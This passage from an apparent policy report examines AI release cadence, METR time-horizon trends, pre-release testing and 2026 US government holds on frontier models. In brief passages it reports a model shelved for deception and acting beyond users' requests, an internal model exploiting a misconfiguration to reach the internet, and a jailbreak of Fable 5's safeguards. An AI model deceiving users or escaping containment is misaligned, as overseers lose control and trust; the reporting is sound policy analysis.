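where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's "50 percent time horizon". It is a measure of difficulty in units of human time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need much less than ten hours to do the work, and it fails half the time on tasks of that length. For a higher success rate the horizon is far shorter: in February 2026 an estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours at 50 percent but only about one hour at 80 percent.

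In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. The best recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). For 2019 to 2025, METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months, which slightly more than triples the horizon each year. At the current rate, the horizon would lengthen by about 56 percent over Anthropic's median interval of 70 days between releases. Individual releases can differ widely from this average, as the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows.

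METR's estimate of the doubling time is more certain than its estimates of the time horizons in hours. METR often has to estimate how long a task would take a person, particularly when the task is long. In January 2026 it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that the human times in the November set are also mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

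Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This weakens comparisons with the early years of the trend more than it weakens the recent figure, because leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

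A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are neater than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, because Naam converted a separate index of benchmark scores into METR's units. But OpenAI has also reported weaker results on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 3.6-month figure is best read as the pace on tasks with checkable answers, since the pace on messier work could be quite different.

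### How long testing takes before release

Developers give only rough descriptions of how long they test their models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" finding and fixing weaknesses in the model's safeguards. It used its own models to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and hired outside experts to search for them by hand. It also tested whether the model could break into the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Some of this work continued during the preview, when OpenAI wanted to see whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate users.

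CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, ran additional tests on GPT-5.6 before the department cleared the general release. The preview lasted 13 days, so those tests probably took no longer than that. OpenAI had also shown officials the model's capabilities before the preview began, so the 13 days don't cover everything the government did. Executive Order 14409 envisages 30 days of government access, about twice the length of the preview.

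The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests leading models, evaluated OpenAI's o1 with CAISI's predecessor before the model's release in 2024. The two institutes warned in their published findings that they had limited time and resources and might have found more with a longer test.

Outside experts have sometimes had much longer. In a statement published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o "for several months before deployment". They tested successive versions while OpenAI was still training the model and adding safeguards, so the testing did not delay the release by several months. But some of the versions they tested never reached customers, and a late change to the model could have made their earlier results unreliable.

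A serious finding can come shortly before release, as it did with OpenAI's first Astra model. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, about two or three weeks later. Those weeks cover only OpenAI's response to the finding. Testing took longer overall, since it had clearly been under way for some time before the disclosure.

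Sources most often put testing time at weeks, or at months where testing overlaps with training. No one has published a full testing schedule for a frontier model comparable to the NRC's milestones for a reactor, with start and end dates and the hours worked.

### What more staff and computing can shorten

Automated attacks are the easiest part of testing to speed up, because they can run on many chips at once. OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would take about 29 days on a thousand chips and about three on ten thousand. Repeated runs of the same benchmark can also be done in parallel.

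Long tasks are harder to speed up. An AI agent that spends six hours breaking into a simulated network has to see the result of each step before choosing the next, so extra chips let testers run more attempts at once but don't make each attempt much faster. Faster chips or software help, but make the results somewhat less accurate. OpenAI ran one set of hacking tests on an internal service that was faster than its public one, then adjusted the times. At the public service's speed, some of those runs would have exceeded the test's limits of two and six hours.

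Collecting human comparison data also takes a minimum amount of time. Suppose an evaluator wants three people to attempt each of 30 tasks, and each attempt takes 40 hours, for a total of 3,600 hours of skilled work. Ninety people could finish in a working week, but adding more people wouldn't shorten that, because each attempt takes one person the whole week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, tasks hard enough to test the best models would take two weeks per attempt after 3.6 months and four weeks after 7.2 months.

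An evaluator can collect most of this data before a new model exists and reuse it for every developer. Collecting it delays a release only when the available tasks are too easy for the new model, which is already happening. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that people finished most of the original tasks in eight hours or less, so METR has had to build longer ones. Estimating the human times, as METR often does, avoids the wait but makes the results less certain.

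Expert study of the results is probably the hardest step to speed up. In the browser tests, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. Someone had to decide whether that fell short of the Critical threshold, and whether a determined person could have supplied the missing steps. More experts can read more transcripts, but they still have to agree on what the transcripts mean. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this can be, although it examined the company's research and did not test a model before release. METR had deep access, yet much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

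AI will take over some of this work, and METR already uses automated analysis of transcripts. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. The best recent model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it, so this limit may not last long.

### When a model fails its tests

All these estimates assume that the model passes. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had reportedly expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks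 done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI made this decision after its own tests and gave up a product it had nearly finished. This shows that a developer's testing can stop a release. But OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result, so we can't tell from this case whether another company would have done the same, or whether OpenAI would have if a rival had been about to launch something better. Even with more staff, OpenAI would not have met the October date unless it could also have found the cause, retrained the model and tested it again within weeks.

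In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The company now keeps models in isolated environments during research and tests their alignment (whether they behave as intended) when its staff start using them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring adds 20 percent to computing needs during development, and predicts that pauses in training will lengthen release cycles. Release dates so far don't clearly show a slowdown. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, two to three months after GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had left similar gaps between releases before the new requirements.

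## The US government's pre-release reviews of AI models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected users. This led the White House to start work on an executive order about government access to such models. By the end of June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its own. Each restriction lasted less than three weeks.

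### How the order arrived at 30 days

A May draft of the order reportedly allowed up to 90 days of government review. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, describes that review as mandatory and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for 14 days, but neither point is well established. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly lobbied President Trump before the White House withdrew the draft. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the program should be.

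Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, established a voluntary process for giving the government access to AI models before release. The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still in development. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.

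The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) correctly states. Many accounts get this wrong. For example, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes the 30 days as coming before public release. The difference could add weeks to the wait for public release. If a developer hands over a model on September 1 and the government uses all 30 days, trusted partners could have it on October 1. If they then had it to themselves for 13 days, as GPT-5.6's first customers did, the public would get it on October 14, 43 days after the government did.

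The order does not set a safety standard that models must meet, or call for a decision when the 30 days end. It also gives developers no right to go to court if officials take longer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and leaves it unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

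On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block the model's response when a request looks like an attempt at hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not get anything dangerous.

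According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards in the weeks before launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on its own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

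The administration said it was acting on national security grounds. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

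Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It said that the letter contained no specifics and that the Amazon technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including the company's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If those results are right, the technique gave attackers little they didn't already have. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has said much less in public about its evidence, so it is hard to judge whether officials had a stronger case than Anthropic describes.

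Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

The government restored access in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is a much broader goal than fixing one jailbreak.

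### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch. On June 24 Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

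The source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. TechSpot cited a report that the administration also wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could get access.

The limited release began on June 26. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI sent the government the names of prospective customers, and officials gave feedback. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch that day. OpenAI said it had agreed to the request because doing so seemed the best way to reach broad availability within weeks. It added that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them.

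OpenAI used the time for further testing and planned to have human experts attack the safeguards for two weeks. CAISI ran its own tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. It is unclear exactly what CAISI examined, though hacking was the government's main stated concern. On July 7, a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced the general release that night and opened the model to everyone on July 9.

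The White House denied approving anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases belonged entirely to the companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that OpenAI had wanted an open launch on June 26. OpenAI changed its plans because of the request, though it could perhaps have refused.

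### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but declined to reveal the framework's contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

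Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for another *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4. They said the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During a 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

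Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more reliable results than testing an early version, but the review is more likely to delay a product that is ready to sell.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling". Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework made public. Stan argues that secrecy favors the large companies that have seen the rules.

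The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The agencies may also have changed the order's wording about trusted partners, so the 30 days may end at a different point in practice.

### The argument that this is licensing in practice

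Critics of different political views have called these arrangements a form of licensing. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calling them a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calling them "informal" licensing without consistent rules.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though he concedes that no single one does. The Commerce Department first showed that it could take a model off the market almost immediately. Two weeks later OpenAI, knowing what had happened to Anthropic, agreed to limit its launch. In Conner's view, every "voluntary" request now carries an implicit threat of export controls.

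The timing only partly supports him, because OpenAI was already working with officials before the directive. The threat is more plausible if Politico is right that Anthropic had resisted a voluntary withdrawal, since a company that refuses a request can then expect an order. The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 doesn't remove that threat, because it applies only to the executive order's section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department used its export-control powers.

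"Licensing" seems a fair description of how the government handled GPT-5.6 between June 26 and July 9, when customers needed government clearance to use the model, much as they might under a deployment license. The term fits the wider system less well. An applicant for a reactor license knows what evidence to file and who will decide, and opponents can request a hearing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June 26 post from the Foundation for American Innovation, complains that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for releasing a model as capable as Mythos. That uncertainty also affects review times, because developers can't prepare evidence for a standard they haven't seen, and officials without a standard have no clear point at which to stop asking for more.

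Conner also worries that a president could secretly delay one company's model while letting through that of a rival, perhaps one in which his family had invested. He points to the administration's other dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department labeled a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026. But Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by law. Both object mainly to secrecy and unchecked discretion.

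### Models released since the summer

Less is known about how the government handled later models. Google said on July 21 that it had given officials access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing it, according to Forlini. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and Altman spoke favorably that month of a voluntary government review of a forthcoming Astra model. It is unclear how long either review lasted, or whether officials examined Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

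OpenAI again used a staged release for GPT-6 Astra. Organizations in a program called Daybreak Access got the model first, and paying customers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The company had itself slowed the release to allow more safety testing, so the time between its first warning about the model and the launch can't be counted as government review.

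SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a private test in which the biosecurity group looked for capabilities and weak safeguards that could help someone misuse biology. The group got access to the model on October 26 and reported preliminary findings four days later. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17, 22 days after the group got access.

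### What the cases show about review times

| Case | Start and end | Time | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Directive to approval for selected US organizations | 14 days | Unclear |
| Fable 5 | Directive to end of export controls | 18 days | Safeguards against hacking |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited release to reported "green light" | 11 days | Unclear, but probably hacking |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (private test) | First access to final report | 18 days | Biological misuse |

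All four periods are well under 30 days. They suggest that skilled testers can answer a narrow question about a frontier model in two or three weeks, at least when the developer cooperates closely. For Fable 5, that was enough time for Anthropic to build a fix and CAISI to test it.

Before the holds, however, government officials had already helped attack Fable 5's safeguards ahead of its launch and had seen GPT-5.6 ahead of its limited release. The table therefore understates the total work, much as the 14-month figure does for Clinch River.

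The reviews were also much narrower than a full safety review. Executive Order 14409 defines covered models by their hacking ability, and the Fable 5 safeguards that CAISI tested were against hacking. A model could pass such a review and still help someone make a biological weapon, deceive its users or act outside its instructions. SecureBio needed 18 days for biology alone. A government could test for different risks at the same time, so a full review could take less time than the separate tests added together, but it would need more specialists and someone to weigh the combined results. The Congressional Research Service warns that even the 30-day review may be too short to identify potential risks.

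Fable 5's problem was also relatively easy to fix, because Anthropic could add a filter without retraining the underlying model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved deceptively, and no government review has yet had to deal with a fault in a model's own behavior. The two holds are therefore weak evidence of how long a review would take if the model failed it.

The government's testing before launch also did not settle whether Fable 5 was safe. Three days after the launch, officials acted on a report from outside researchers. Either the earlier tests had missed the technique in the report or other officials took it more seriously than the testers had. A regulator that approved models would face the same problem, because users and researchers will keep finding weaknesses after release. It would need a quick way to decide which findings justify withdrawing an approval. Anthropic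 and several other companies have started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, partly because governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

A permanent system would also have to handle more models than the two the government dealt with in June, both of which had the attention of a cabinet secretary. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new leading model about every 26 days, so if each review took 30 days, slightly more than one would be under way at a time on average. That seems manageable for a well-staffed office, but the count leaves out other developers, smaller models with strong hacking skills and models that need a second review.

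## Would approval come after the model is out of date?

If licensing an AI model took as long as the government's holds did in 2026, most developers would get a decision before they had a successor ready. A review as long as the NRC's review of Clinch River would end only after the developer had built several newer models, and opponents of licensing usually have a wait of that length in mind.

### The argument and its premises

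In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) contrasts AI developers' cycles, often measured in months, with the five to nine years the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes to review the safety of a new aircraft. Castro concludes that having to ask permission would discourage companies from experimenting. Supporters of licensing worry about delay too. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for frontier AI modeled on the FAA's, but warns that the acceptable delay may be small in an industry "where no lead is ever longer than a year". It cites nuclear energy as a case in which approval rules stifled innovation, though it adds that overregulation may not fully explain the industry's decline.

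Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewing a frontier model would take a year or more, as reviews by other federal agencies often do.
2. Developers replace their leading models every few months.
3. Approval is worth little once the developer has replaced the model.
4. Therefore, a license for each finished model would mostly produce worthless approvals.

The first premise is the least certain, because review times differ widely between agencies. *Certified Safe* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut its median review of a new drug from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, while approving many more drugs. These figures exclude clinical trials, which can take a decade. AI developers spend weeks or months on the equivalent testing.

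The argument also draws on the older idea that law lags behind technology, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". In 1980 David Collingridge described a related dilemma: regulators at first know too little about a new technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting early could entrench ineffective policies, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. *Radical Optionality* adds that people are disinclined to accept what exponential growth implies, which makes fast-improving AI even harder to govern.

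These works are mainly about how quickly governments make rules, not how quickly they review applications. A regulator could take a week to apply an old standard or two years to apply a current one. It therefore helps to separate the claims that the developer has replaced the product, that the test evidence is stale, and that the standard itself is out of date.

### How far the frontier moves during a review

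Dividing the review time by the release interval gives the number of newer models a developer would have ready by the decision. The table uses an interval of 77 days, the time between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The last column shows how much the time horizon of the best models would grow during the review. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) in T months.

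| Review time | Example | Newer models from the same developer | Growth of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Government access under Executive Order 14409 | 0.4 | 1.2 times |
| 11 months | Median FDA review of a new drug, 2022 | 4.3 | 8 times |
| 14 months | NRC review of Clinch River | 5.5 | 15 times |
| 18 months | Limit on reactor reviews under Executive Order 14300 | 7.1 | 32 times |

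The growth column describes models at the frontier. A model that can handle ten-hour tasks when its developer applies will have the same ability 14 months later. By then the best new models could handle tasks of about 150 hours, or nearly a month of full-time work.

These factors are rough. Changing the doubling time by 10 percent either way, roughly the limit in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, would put the 14-month factor between 12 and 20. A bigger problem is that METR's trend may not hold for messier work. Naam reports that from June to October, the task horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The formula also gives implausible results over long periods, such as a factor of about 100,000 for five years, the low end of Castro's range for aircraft.

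The number of newer models also depends on what counts as new. If only full generations count, such as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6, a 14-month review would span about one.

A 14-month review could last longer than some frontier models stay on sale, but the wait matters much less for a reactor. It is about 3 percent of the 40 years an operating license can last. Adding 18 months for the operating-license review that Clinch River still needs brings the total to nearly 7 percent. The plant's electricity will also be worth the same whether or not someone has designed a better reactor in the meantime.

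### When test evidence goes stale

A test result describes a model with the tools and attacks that existed on the day of the test. Even if the model's weights stay fixed throughout a review, people may connect it to better tools or discover a jailbreak that no tester tried. Officials heard of a new way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch. Results from early in a 14-month review could miss many such changes.

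Evidence can also become outdated in the developer's favor. If other models with the same hacking skills go on sale during the review, or software makers fix the flaws the model can find, releasing it will add less danger than it would have at the start.

In either case, the regulator can repeat the most time-sensitive tests shortly before it decides. The 2026 cases suggest that testing a narrow question takes two or three weeks, which would add little to a 14-month review. It would lengthen a 30-day review considerably, but the results would seldom be old enough to need repeating.

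### When the standard is out of date

Faster reviews don't help if the regulator is applying an outdated standard. *Certified Safe* notes that AI models saturate virtually all benchmarks within a few years, meaning they score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Early in 2026, METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the benchmark was nearly saturated, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If a license had required a horizon below 24 hours, METR's tests could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 qualified.

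The thresholds for requiring a license also go out of date. *Certified Safe* proposes a threshold based on the computation used to train a model. It cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer 18 months from now could match today's performance with about a fifth of the computation, and so avoid a threshold that would cover an equally capable model today. The regulator could lower the threshold, but as chips get cheaper it would then have to deal with far more developers. *Certified Safe* projected that the cost of a model at its threshold would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028.

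A limit based on pretraining loss alone could also miss a large gain in dangerous skills. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

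How quickly a standard catches up depends on how long the agency takes to change its rules. The NRC has already spent more than 18 months on the rewrite that Executive Order 14300 requires, long enough for AI time horizons to grow 32-fold at the current pace. Agencies designed the voluntary framework for AI in two months, but in private. If a licensing law required a full rulemaking to change each test, the tests would probably be out of date even with one-day reviews.

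### Overlapping reviews

A developer can file a new application while the regulator is still reviewing the last one. Suppose it finishes a model every 77 days and each review takes 426 days, or 14 months. It files for model A on day 0, model B on day 77 and model C on day 154. The regulator approves A on day 426, B on day 503 and C on day 580. Customers still get a new model every 77 days. Each one is 14 months old when it arrives, but it is the best model the developer can legally sell until the next approval.

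This greatly weakens the third premise, that approving a replaced model is worth little. The approved model is out of date compared with what its developer has built since, but customers can't buy those newer models yet. (Rivals that don't need a license might sell them something better, which is a separate problem.) Customers do lose early access. At the current pace, a 14-month review would permanently keep the frontier's time horizon about 15 times as long as that of the models they can use, compared with about 1.2 times as long under a 30-day review. The longer review would also leave customers with no new models for the first 14 months after the law took effect, unless Congress phased it in.

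Overlapping reviews work only if the regulator can handle many applications at once. By Little's law, the average number open equals the number that arrive each month multiplied by the length of a review in months. Five developers that each apply every 2.5 months would submit two applications a month, or 24 a year. With 14-month reviews, an average of 28 applications would be open at once, compared with two for one-month reviews. *Certified Safe* expected no more than a few projects a year, because it assumed that only the largest training runs would need approval.

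The number of staff needed depends on how many staff hours each review takes, not on how many months it lasts. If an AI review took the 16,500 hours that NRC staff estimated for Clinch River, 24 reviews a year would require about 270 full-time staff. That is about a sixth of the NRC's positions in direct regulatory work, so the number isn't outlandish. Finding the right people might be harder. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that about 5 percent of people with PhDs in AI work in government, compared with about 9 percent of all PhD holders.

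Even a modest shortage of staff would soon delay approvals. If the agency received two applications a month but finished only one and a half, it would have six extra applications waiting after a year, and the next applicant would wait four months longer. After three years, the extra wait would be a year. The queue would keep growing until the agency hired more people, examined each model less closely or received fewer applications.

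### When developers would withdraw or release less often

A developer that finishes a better model while an older one is under review must decide whether to continue the older application. Suppose the regulator will approve the old model in R months and the new one in S months. The old model would then be the developer's best approved model for S − R months. Continuing makes sense if the extra profit in that period exceeds the remaining cost of the review, regardless of what the developer has already spent.

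If every review takes the same time, the old model still gets its usual 77 days as the best on sale, so the developer would normally continue with its review. The developer would withdraw the old model if the regulator could approve the new one about as soon, perhaps by reusing most of the evidence. For example, if the old model had ten months of review left and the new one needed only eight, the old one would never be the best on sale.

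Developers would be more tempted to withdraw applications if the agency accepted only one per developer at a time. With 14-month reviews, a developer could then release a model only every 14 months, and would want to substitute each better model it finished. But if each substitution restarted the review, a developer that finished a model every 77 days and always substituted it would never get approval, so it would eventually have to settle on one model and wait for the review to finish.

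An approval can also be useful after its product is out of date, because a regulator that knows the old design can review the next one faster, as the NRC did with NuScale's newer reactor design.

Developers might also abandon some releases. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases, notes that companies have launched some models late in those markets and others not at all, and examines how far regulation was the cause.

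Licensing could also lengthen the release interval itself, because a developer that pays for each application has a reason to save up improvements. A simple model shows how much this might matter. Suppose each launch, including the application, costs F. Suppose also that improvements accumulate steadily, so that holding back t months of them costs gt per month. If the developer launches every I months, it spends F/I a month on launches and loses an average of gI/2 a month by holding improvements back. The total is lowest when

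I = √(2F/g)

If licensing made each launch four times as expensive, the best interval between releases would double from 77 days to 154. A 14-month review would then span 2.8 newer releases instead of 5.5, and the number of open applications would fall from 28 to 14. Dividing review time by today's release interval therefore probably overstates how many newer models would come out during a review. Competition pushes developers toward shorter intervals, though, since one that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

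With fewer releases, each new model would differ more from anything the regulator or the public had seen. If minor updates needed no new license, developers would also have an incentive to describe large changes as minor. Carpenter (2024) lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons an FDA-style license might suit frontier AI poorly.

### The case for slower releases

So far, delay has counted only as a drawback. But leaders of the main AI companies now say publicly that AI is improving too fast. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed within hours. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing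 the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over developing better AI.

If these executives are right, releasing models to the public later could be good. Safety researchers could study each model for longer before release, and software makers could fix flaws that it might exploit. But both would need access during the review, so a license that barred all outside use would waste much of that time.

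A queue of applications is also a crude way to slow AI down, because it delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones, for a period that may depend mostly on staffing. Under Pachocki's more precise proposal, each company would commit not to cross a capability limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. That could take longer than 14 months or much less. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation but accepts short delays to finish safety testing as "a reasonable compromise". Trent is more suspicious of the companies' motives and argues that talk of slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the firms already at the frontier.

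### Models that stay inside the company

Delaying a release doesn't slow development much if the company can keep using the model itself. In November, AP (2026) reported a METR analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Companies increasingly use AI to build new models. During a 14-month review, a developer could use the model under review to build the next one, then use that one to build another. Licensing releases could widen the gap between the models the company has and those everyone else can use. It would also keep the newest models from the customers and outside researchers who find many of the models' faults.

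Outsiders already struggle to follow what happens inside these companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has released a snapshot of its own figures. But commercial secrecy limits such disclosure. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

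An unreleased model can also cause trouble directly. Lorica reports that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A license that covered only public release would not have covered this incident.

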